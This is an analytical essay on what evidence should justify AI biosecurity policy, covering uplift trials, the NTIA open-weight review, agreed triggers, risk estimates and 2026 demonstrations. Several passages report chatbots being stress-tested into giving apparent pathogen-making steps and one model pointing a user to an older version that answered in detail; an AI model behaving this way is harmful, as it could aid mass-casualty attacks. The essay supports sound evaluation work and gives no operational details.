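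### How a weak warning weakens later ones

Bayes' rule shows how an early overstatement can do damage years later. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real, and then hears a warning from a group that would give one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The official should now be 67% confident. But suppose the official has learned from past experience that the group would warn 60% of the time even if there were no danger. The same warning then justifies a confidence of only

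(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 25%

An official without the time or training to examine the group's new evidence can judge it only by the group's reputation, even if the evidence is excellent.

A reassuring result from a group with a reputation for alarm, by contrast, can be unusually persuasive. Anyone who suspected RAND of wanting to find a danger had an extra reason to believe it when it found none. That is a sensible reason to trust RAND's honesty, but it doesn't make up for the study's small size.

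Some people read too much into the null results of January 2024. The same month, a congressional commission on biotechnology concluded that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of a bioweapon. Peppin and colleagues quote this with approval and infer from the lack of a statistically significant difference that current chatbots do not "meaningfully increase" the risk that someone could plan and conduct an attack. But neither RAND's study nor OpenAI's could rule out a modest gain. Their review also states that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although its table marks the significance of Anthropic's 2024 result as unclear. Walsh (2024) was more careful and asked whether something else had affected RAND's results.

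Opponents can also dismiss evidence because of who is connected with it. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* describes RAND as having heavily shaped Biden's order and as increasingly entwined with a movement that promotes "AI doom narratives". Someone who accepts that account has a reason to ignore RAND's next study, whatever its design, and probably to overlook the reassuring results of its last one.

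### The cost of saying nothing

Researchers who wait until harm is obvious avoid being accused of raising a false alarm, but their warning may come too late to be of much use. Semafor notes that Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to ban bomb-making instructions from the internet in 1995, several weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, when the danger was no longer hypothetical. By the time Congress passed a narrow ban, the instructions were already circulating, and the ban seems to have had little effect. An open-weight model would be similarly hard to restrict once released.

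Staying silent can also damage scientists' credibility. If a chatbot had helped someone start an epidemic in 2025, people would have asked why the scientists who had seen the models improve in 2023 said nothing. Reassuring the public carries a similar risk. Peppin and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biology. That was a fair description of the published studies, but a single attack would have made it notorious.

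Even good forecasters lose some credibility. If they correctly give a disaster a 10% chance of happening within three years, nothing happens nine times out of ten, and many listeners will remember a false alarm. They could avoid this only by keeping quiet about every serious but unlikely danger. Calling pandemic agents "widely accessible" in an abstract, based on a one-hour classroom exercise, further damaged the researchers' credibility. They could have avoided that by publishing the same exercise in June 2023 with an abstract as careful as the rest of the paper.

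### Signs of lost trust

Measuring how much the exercises reduced trust in biosecurity researchers would require surveys of the same officials from before and after 2023, and a way to separate the effect of the exercises from that of the stories about money. Published criticism is a cruder guide because it shows what critics argued, not how many people they persuaded.

The specialists who objected most clearly to the early evidence mostly wanted better tests. Peppin and colleagues ask for studies with clear controls that cover every stage of an attack. Epoch AI later judged that the companies' evaluations did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could make weapons, but it thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adopting stricter safeguards in 2025. In early 2026, Transformer described the most serious warnings as still based on limited evidence. Most of the biosecurity experts it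 interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. The article still recommended DNA screening. Doubts about the evidence do not seem to have turned these people against precautions.

Concern among researchers did not disappear either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a survey of 272 researchers, who put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 12%, even with efforts to prevent it. That category covers more than biology, and the figure is weak evidence of how worried the wider public is, because people who agree to assess AI risks may be more worried than most.

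Political opposition is harder to interpret. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harms, including help with biological weapons. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had signed the letter to NIST, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers over demonstrated ones such as deepfakes. Her objection resembles the earlier complaint about evidence, but Anna Eshoo, who joined her in opposing the bill, had urged the White House in 2022 to address biosecurity risks from AI, so she is unlikely to have dismissed the subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He complained that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, but said in the same message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

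### Distrust with other causes

The loudest critics objected mainly to other things, which suggests that the 2023 exercises did not cause most of the later distrust. Cruz mainly accused RAND of censorship, saying it had helped the Biden administration police speech on social media, and he called NIST's AI safety standards "woke". A class exercise with a search-only control group would not have reassured him. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark about how strange and unpredictable AI systems were becoming, and he was angry about state AI laws.

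The funding dispute has also spread beyond biology. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that Matheny, while in the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that let Georgetown University keep paying his salary while the government reimbursed it. The newspaper's main example of a policy Anthropic liked was the restriction on selling advanced chips to China. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

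Weak evidence and suspicion about money reinforce each other. A reader who finds very little evidence for a confident claim will naturally wonder why so many people repeated it, and a shared funder is an easy explanation. 1a3orn's post moves from the missing control group to Open Philanthropy in this way. The exercises probably did the most damage among readers like 1a3orn, who care about AI policy and check footnotes. Such readers are few, but Semafor reported that AI researchers shared the post widely.

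The Trump administration's conduct suggests that the early claims did not discredit the whole subject. It revoked Biden's order and let its biosecurity staff dwindle, which could reflect disbelief, but it also cut public health much more generally, laying off nearly a quarter of the health department by Transformer's account. A scientist told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the change of administration had been especially disruptive for biosecurity. In 2025 the administration promised biological testing of AI models and stricter DNA screening, though it missed its deadline for the new screening rules. Its June 2026 order on powerful models left biology out, and *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) calls the order a cybersecurity measure "on its face". Officials may have doubted the biological danger, but they had also just seen models break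 into computer networks, and nobody had shown them anything comparable in a wet lab.

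## What evidence advocates and officials should demand

Nobody can safely demonstrate a biological attack the way they can demonstrate a model breaking into a computer network, so officials have to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much is enough. Researchers and government bodies have proposed several standards since 2023. They mostly agree on what good evidence looks like, but disagree about what to do until someone produces it.

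### Comparing a model with what already exists

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues ask anyone who warns about misuse of open-weight models to cover six points:

1. who might cause the harm, and how
2. how large the risk is without open models
3. what defences already exist
4. what evidence shows that open models add to the risk
5. how easily people could defend against the added risk
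6. what the analysis assumes, and how uncertain it is

The hackathon paper fell short on this list, but the list does not rule out finding that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to sexual images digitally altered without the subject's consent. They concluded that open models add considerable risk there, partly because users can tune a model to depict a particular person. They could cite several real incidents, but biology is different because nobody wants to wait for a pandemic to get that kind of evidence.

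Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover unforeseen dangers. It helps officials judge whether a study shows added risk, but officials need more than that to decide how to respond.

### The open-weight review

Biden's order had asked the Commerce Department to review open-weight models. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July. NTIA assessed the models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to conclude that restrictions were appropriate or to rule them out permanently. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks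 and benefits is extremely difficult".

NTIA therefore recommended monitoring. For each risk, the government would choose early indicators, set a threshold for each indicator and list possible responses. Restrictions on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk", and NTIA would consider them only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It added that prohibiting releases now would also prevent researchers from learning how dangerous the models are, a drawback that advocates of precaution tend to overlook.

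Monitoring helps only if it gives officials time to act. NTIA proposed watching the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models catching up. Officials can see the ability first in the closed model and act before anyone irreversibly releases the weights of a model that has it. But NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released such a model, and that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

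### When a demand for evidence becomes a delay

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to the harm.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". It also set out four milestones: a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a plan for matching policies to circumstances.

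In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write that these milestones are easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", because it is unclear what would count as reaching them. They also report that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The article later gained a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. They worry more broadly that industries use demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

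That history does not fit biological risk well, because Anthropic and OpenAI were among those warning about the danger. It fits some investors better. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's marginal risks.

Casper and colleagues more usefully separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents all produce the missing evidence.

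Developers may fear that paperwork will lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is fair, but a reporting rule produces useful evidence only if it requires the right information. Biden's reporting rule initially required companies to report the results of any relevant tests they had run, but not to compare the model with a search engine, so companies could have complied fully without telling officials anything new about uplift.

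### Triggers agreed in advance

An if-then commitment sets out in advance what will happen if someone makes a particular finding. Transformer recommended this approach in November 2024 because it avoids arguments about whether or when a capability will arrive. People who think chatbots will never help with laboratory work can still agree on what to do if a trial shows that they do.

Panjabi, who had used a trigger agreed in advance to judge the influenza alert of 2023, proposed three for AI in October 2026:

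- someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment
- someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA company, or runs it through an automated laboratory
- there is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work

He deliberately left out a chatbot answering a dangerous question, which was most of what the 2023 exercises had shown.

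These triggers are well chosen, but the actions he pairs with them come too late. For the first trigger, he wants independent experts to red-team models before release, and for the second, he wants tools for tracing AI-designed sequences. Officials would need these measures already in place to find out whether either trigger had been met. For the third, he wants more DNA screening, which is probably worth having anyway. "Substantially" also needs a numerical threshold, or people will repeat the same argument when the result arrives.

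Someone must also be able to find out what happened. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic shut down suspicious research by scientists in 2026 without being able to tell whether it was legitimate. The same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. A government that can interview the scientist and visit the laboratory has a better chance of learning the work's purpose than a company with only a chat log.

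NTIA recommended indicators, thresholds and planned responses in July 2024. More than two years later, Panjabi wrote that nobody had applied this discipline to AI and biology.

### From a trial result to a yearly risk

To put a number on a trigger, officials need to know what a given test result would mean for the risk of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a method for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Roughly, his model is:

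expected deaths a year = people × share able to make the virus × share not caught or stopped × share who try that year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

He makes the first part of this calculation separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with science or engineering degrees, and others. He then asks what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is a randomised trial finding that an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus of a specified difficulty with AI's help. The second is an expert panel judging AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory".

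| | Yearly chance of an epidemic now | If AI crosses both thresholds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 rising to 14,000 |
| Six experts and five superforecasters (medians) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 rising to 8,000 |

Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to about 13%, so its low end is no higher than his central estimate for today. Nobody should treat the output as a measurement, because the inputs include guesses about how many people would try in a given year, and there are very few past cases to base those guesses on.

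The exercise is still useful because it shows what a trial would have to find to matter. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. In the earlier break-even example, the restriction on open-weight models cost $10 billion a year and removed a tenth of the risk that AI adds. It would roughly pay for itself on Righetti's central estimate, but would cost about twice what it saved on the reviewers' medians. The hypothetical $200 million testing requirement would be worth its cost even if the added risk were only a fiftieth of Righetti's estimate.

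No trial has yet reached his laboratory threshold, but even the largest so far, by Hong and colleagues, was too small to exclude a gain that might justify a very expensive measure. When applied to the internet-only group's success rate, the trial's confidence interval extends to a gain of about 11 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since most of the participants were undergraduates and the tasks only modelled the making of a virus.

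### A graded standard

These proposals conflict less if costlier and harder-to-reverse measures require stronger evidence. The table applies that principle to the four kinds of measure officials considered in 2023.

| Measure | Evidence needed | What would count against acting | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding studies | A plausible route to serious harm, and a question that a study could answer; an uncontrolled exercise is enough | A sound study has already answered the question, or no result would change a decision | When the results come out |
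| Requiring reports | Tests showing that models are improving at relevant tasks, and a gap in what officials can otherwise learn | Companies already publish the information, or nobody in government can make use of it | Every year |
| Setting purchasing conditions | A purchase that attackers need, gaps in existing checks, and enough risk, with or without AI, to justify the cost | Tests show that the checks miss most dangerous orders, or delays to research cost more than the risk removed | Two years after the rule takes effect, and after any serious failure |
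| Restricting models | Two independent controlled trials showing a gain in laboratory work above a level named in advance, and an estimate that the added risk outweighs the lost benefits | Trials large enough to detect that gain rule it out, or equally capable models are already free to download | The restriction ends after a year unless new evidence supports it |

Casper and colleagues' distinction explains why requiring reports takes less evidence than imposing restrictions. Neither of their categories fits purchasing conditions well, because those conditions limit what researchers may buy rather than what AI developers may do.

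Reporting rules need yearly review because fixed measures of a model's size go out of date quickly. Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. NTIA pointed out that a later Meta model with 8 billion parameters outperformed an older one with 70 billion on several tests, although only the older model met the order's size threshold.

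One objection to demanding two trials is that a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights before either finished. Delaying the release of one model's weights by a few months would restrict developers far less than a general restriction, so weaker evidence could justify it. Officials might, for instance, require a delay when a closed model of similar ability has outperformed specialists on laboratory problems and a trial of that closed model is under way. The delay should end on a fixed date so that it doesn't become a general restriction without the evidence to justify one.

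Someone who supports a measure but cannot say what would count against it is probably not relying on evidence. Likewise, an opponent who demands a controlled trial should say beforehand what result would persuade them, and should not add requirements after seeing the result.

### What trials cost and how late they arrive

Righetti also helped run the 2025 laboratory trial. In an essay published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, he puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions and an estimated $0.4 million for another. He thinks the main obstacle to such trials is a shortage of people who can run them. A team of four did concentrated work on this one for more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running.

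Companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot run a trial like this before every release. Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps every six months, and testing several models in each. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. Between trials, companies would use quicker tests, and the trials would show how far officials could trust those tests. If officials needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as new models came out.

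Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, far less than a $10 billion restriction. Speed is a bigger problem, because the 2025 trial's results came out about eight months after its first laboratory sessions. At that pace, results for a model released just after one trial began could take 14 months, with six months until the next trial and eight more until its results. Righetti accepts that his schedule works only when a release is reversible to some degree, as it is for a model on a company's own servers. For open-weight models, it would work only if NTIA's policymaking runway were longer than the trial and the decision that followed it combined.

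A trial can also understate what a model makes possible, because its results depend on people's skill at using the model as well as the model's own ability. METR reports that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a chatbot work out what went wrong in an experiment. Officials should therefore check how well participants could use the models before relying on a reassuring result. Righetti urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters can take months to develop. Companies would therefore need an early trigger to start building the safeguards and a later one to switch them on.

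### What to disclose with a demonstration

Advocates will go on giving demonstrations, because they are quick and cheap and officials remember them. A preliminary demonstration can be honest if it comes with these disclosures:

- The missing comparison. The advocate should say that nobody did the same task without the model, and explain why. The hackathon's organisers considered a search-only group and decided against it, which readers of the paper needed to know.
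- The result that would have changed the advocate's mind. This should be written down before the demonstration, along with how many attempts the advocate will make. Otherwise an audience cannot tell one alarming answer in two from one in two hundred.
- Funding and other ties. These include payments from AI companies, confidentiality agreements, and a shared funder behind groups that appear to agree independently.
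- The limits, stated as prominently as the conclusion. If the conclusion is in the abstract or the first minute of a briefing, the main limits belong there too.

Soice and colleagues could have met the last condition by adding two sentences to their abstract, saying that the students also had search engines and that they had not obtained a workable way to cause a pandemic.

### Checking evidence that nobody can publish

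An advocate who has to withhold details because of information hazards can still show those details to independent reviewers. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers publish a redacted version of their safety documents and give the full text to the authorities. The same arrangement would work for biorisk demonstrations.

Reviewers need to compare a chatbot's alarming answers with what people can find without it. Suppose an advocate has 40 answers from a chatbot. Reviewers could ask people with only a search engine to answer the same questions, then have specialists mark all 80 answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. They might report that the chatbot got 30 right and the searchers 24, and that nine of the chatbot's correct answers were to questions the searchers had missed. Those figures would give an attacker almost no help, and reviewers could focus on the nine answers,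 since only those might remove a real obstacle.

Critics should help choose the reviewers, who must be free to publish their verdict. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot for an AI company and was so shaken by the attack plan it produced that he went for a walk. He told The New York Times that the company had added some safeguards, which he thought insufficient, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the product. His warning may be right, but because of that agreement the public cannot learn which company should act on it, and outside scientists cannot check whether the company has done so.

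Government testers can see more and are less dependent on a company's goodwill. CSIS has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluate the most advanced biological design tools for dangerous abilities. The centre could examine evidence from chatbot demonstrations in the same way. Officials have biases too, and may want to justify their agency's budget, so the testers should still publish their methods and overall scores. If even a score would point attackers to a weak model, the testers could delay publication until the company had fixed it.

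### The 2023 order

Most of Biden's order meets this standard, judged by what officials knew on 30 October 2023. The class exercise and the hackathon were enough to justify commissioning studies, and Anthropic's report that larger models did better supported a reporting duty. The purchasing condition did not depend on the chatbot evidence. Gopal and colleagues' liability proposal, which Biden did not adopt, would have discouraged releases much as a restriction does, and the evidence for it fell far short of the standard.

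The order was weaker on the details. It left comparisons out of its two main studies. It also did not say what finding would end the reporting duty, so supporters could have defended the duty indefinitely and opponents could attack it whatever the tests showed.

In hindsight, the case for requiring reports is stronger than it was in 2023, because models have improved so much since then. A general restriction still lacks the laboratory evidence required in the table.

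### Two demonstrations in 2026

The 2023 pattern has continued. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app that got popular chatbots to give what looked like detailed instructions for making two dangerous pathogens. CivAI, the AI education non-profit that built the app, kept it private but demonstrated it about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials.

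The app was good evidence about safeguards. Senior staff in one congressional office were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such answers. But the app showed older models, and the companies had since tightened the safeguards on their most powerful models. Staff who did not know this could have misjudged what the newest models would do.

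The app was much weaker as evidence of uplift. CivAI said independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct", which is more checking than the MIT class did. Google replied that it could not verify research it had not seen. In Anthropic's own trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen below the company's threshold for danger. TIME mentions no comparison with a search engine. Siddharth Hiregowdara, a CivAI co-founder, said AI was very helpful with tacit laboratory knowledge, a claim that only a trial with people working in a laboratory could establish.

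CivAI estimates that AI increased the number of people able to recreate a certain type of virus from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2025, according to Gross (2025), who saw an earlier demonstration. Gross's article, *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, gives no method for the estimate. Righetti's estimate of how many people could engineer a virus without further help from AI has a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. The two definitions may differ, but both of CivAI's figures fall within that range, so the reported increase could be smaller than the uncertainty about the starting number.

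The New York Times based its April 2026 article on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared. It withheld dangerous details and showed the transcripts to seven specialists. One, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Another, Jens Kuhn, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The AI companies responded that the conversations did not give enough detail for anyone to cause harm.

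The New York Times did better on disclosure than most. It reported that Kevin Esvelt, who supplied several of the conversations, had consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the newspaper was suing OpenAI. It quoted sceptics and mentioned research in which chatbots gave novices little help with the full range of laboratory work. But it did not say how many conversations the scientists had held to get the ones they shared, and many of the people asking the questions were experts. Mixing in some answers compiled with a search engine would have let the seven specialists judge what the chatbots added.

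The article also describes a physician in India whom police arrested in August 2025 and accused of preparing a toxin for a terrorist attack. An investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. The case is limited evidence of uplift. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by the end of that year, according to TIME, so some would-be attackers would have consulted it whether or not it helped them. OpenAI said the information he sought was already online. Assessing uplift requires knowing what he could do after consulting these tools that he could not have done without them. Investigators with access to his devices and search history might be able to find out.

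Both demonstrations easily justify more research, and both support requiring companies to test and report on their safeguards. The reports should cover every model a company still offers, because the newspaper found that Claude refused some questions about an agricultural threat but suggested switching to an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said it deliberately offered older models because they were less likely to provide harmful information. Independent testers could check that claim in an afternoon by asking both versions the same questions.

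Esvelt thinks companies should go further and withhold a wider range of biological information from the public, sharing it only with approved users. A company can do that on its own servers and undo it later, so it could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government would need for a legal restriction. It would still have to take into account the scientists who are refused help with legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback when it says it accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".
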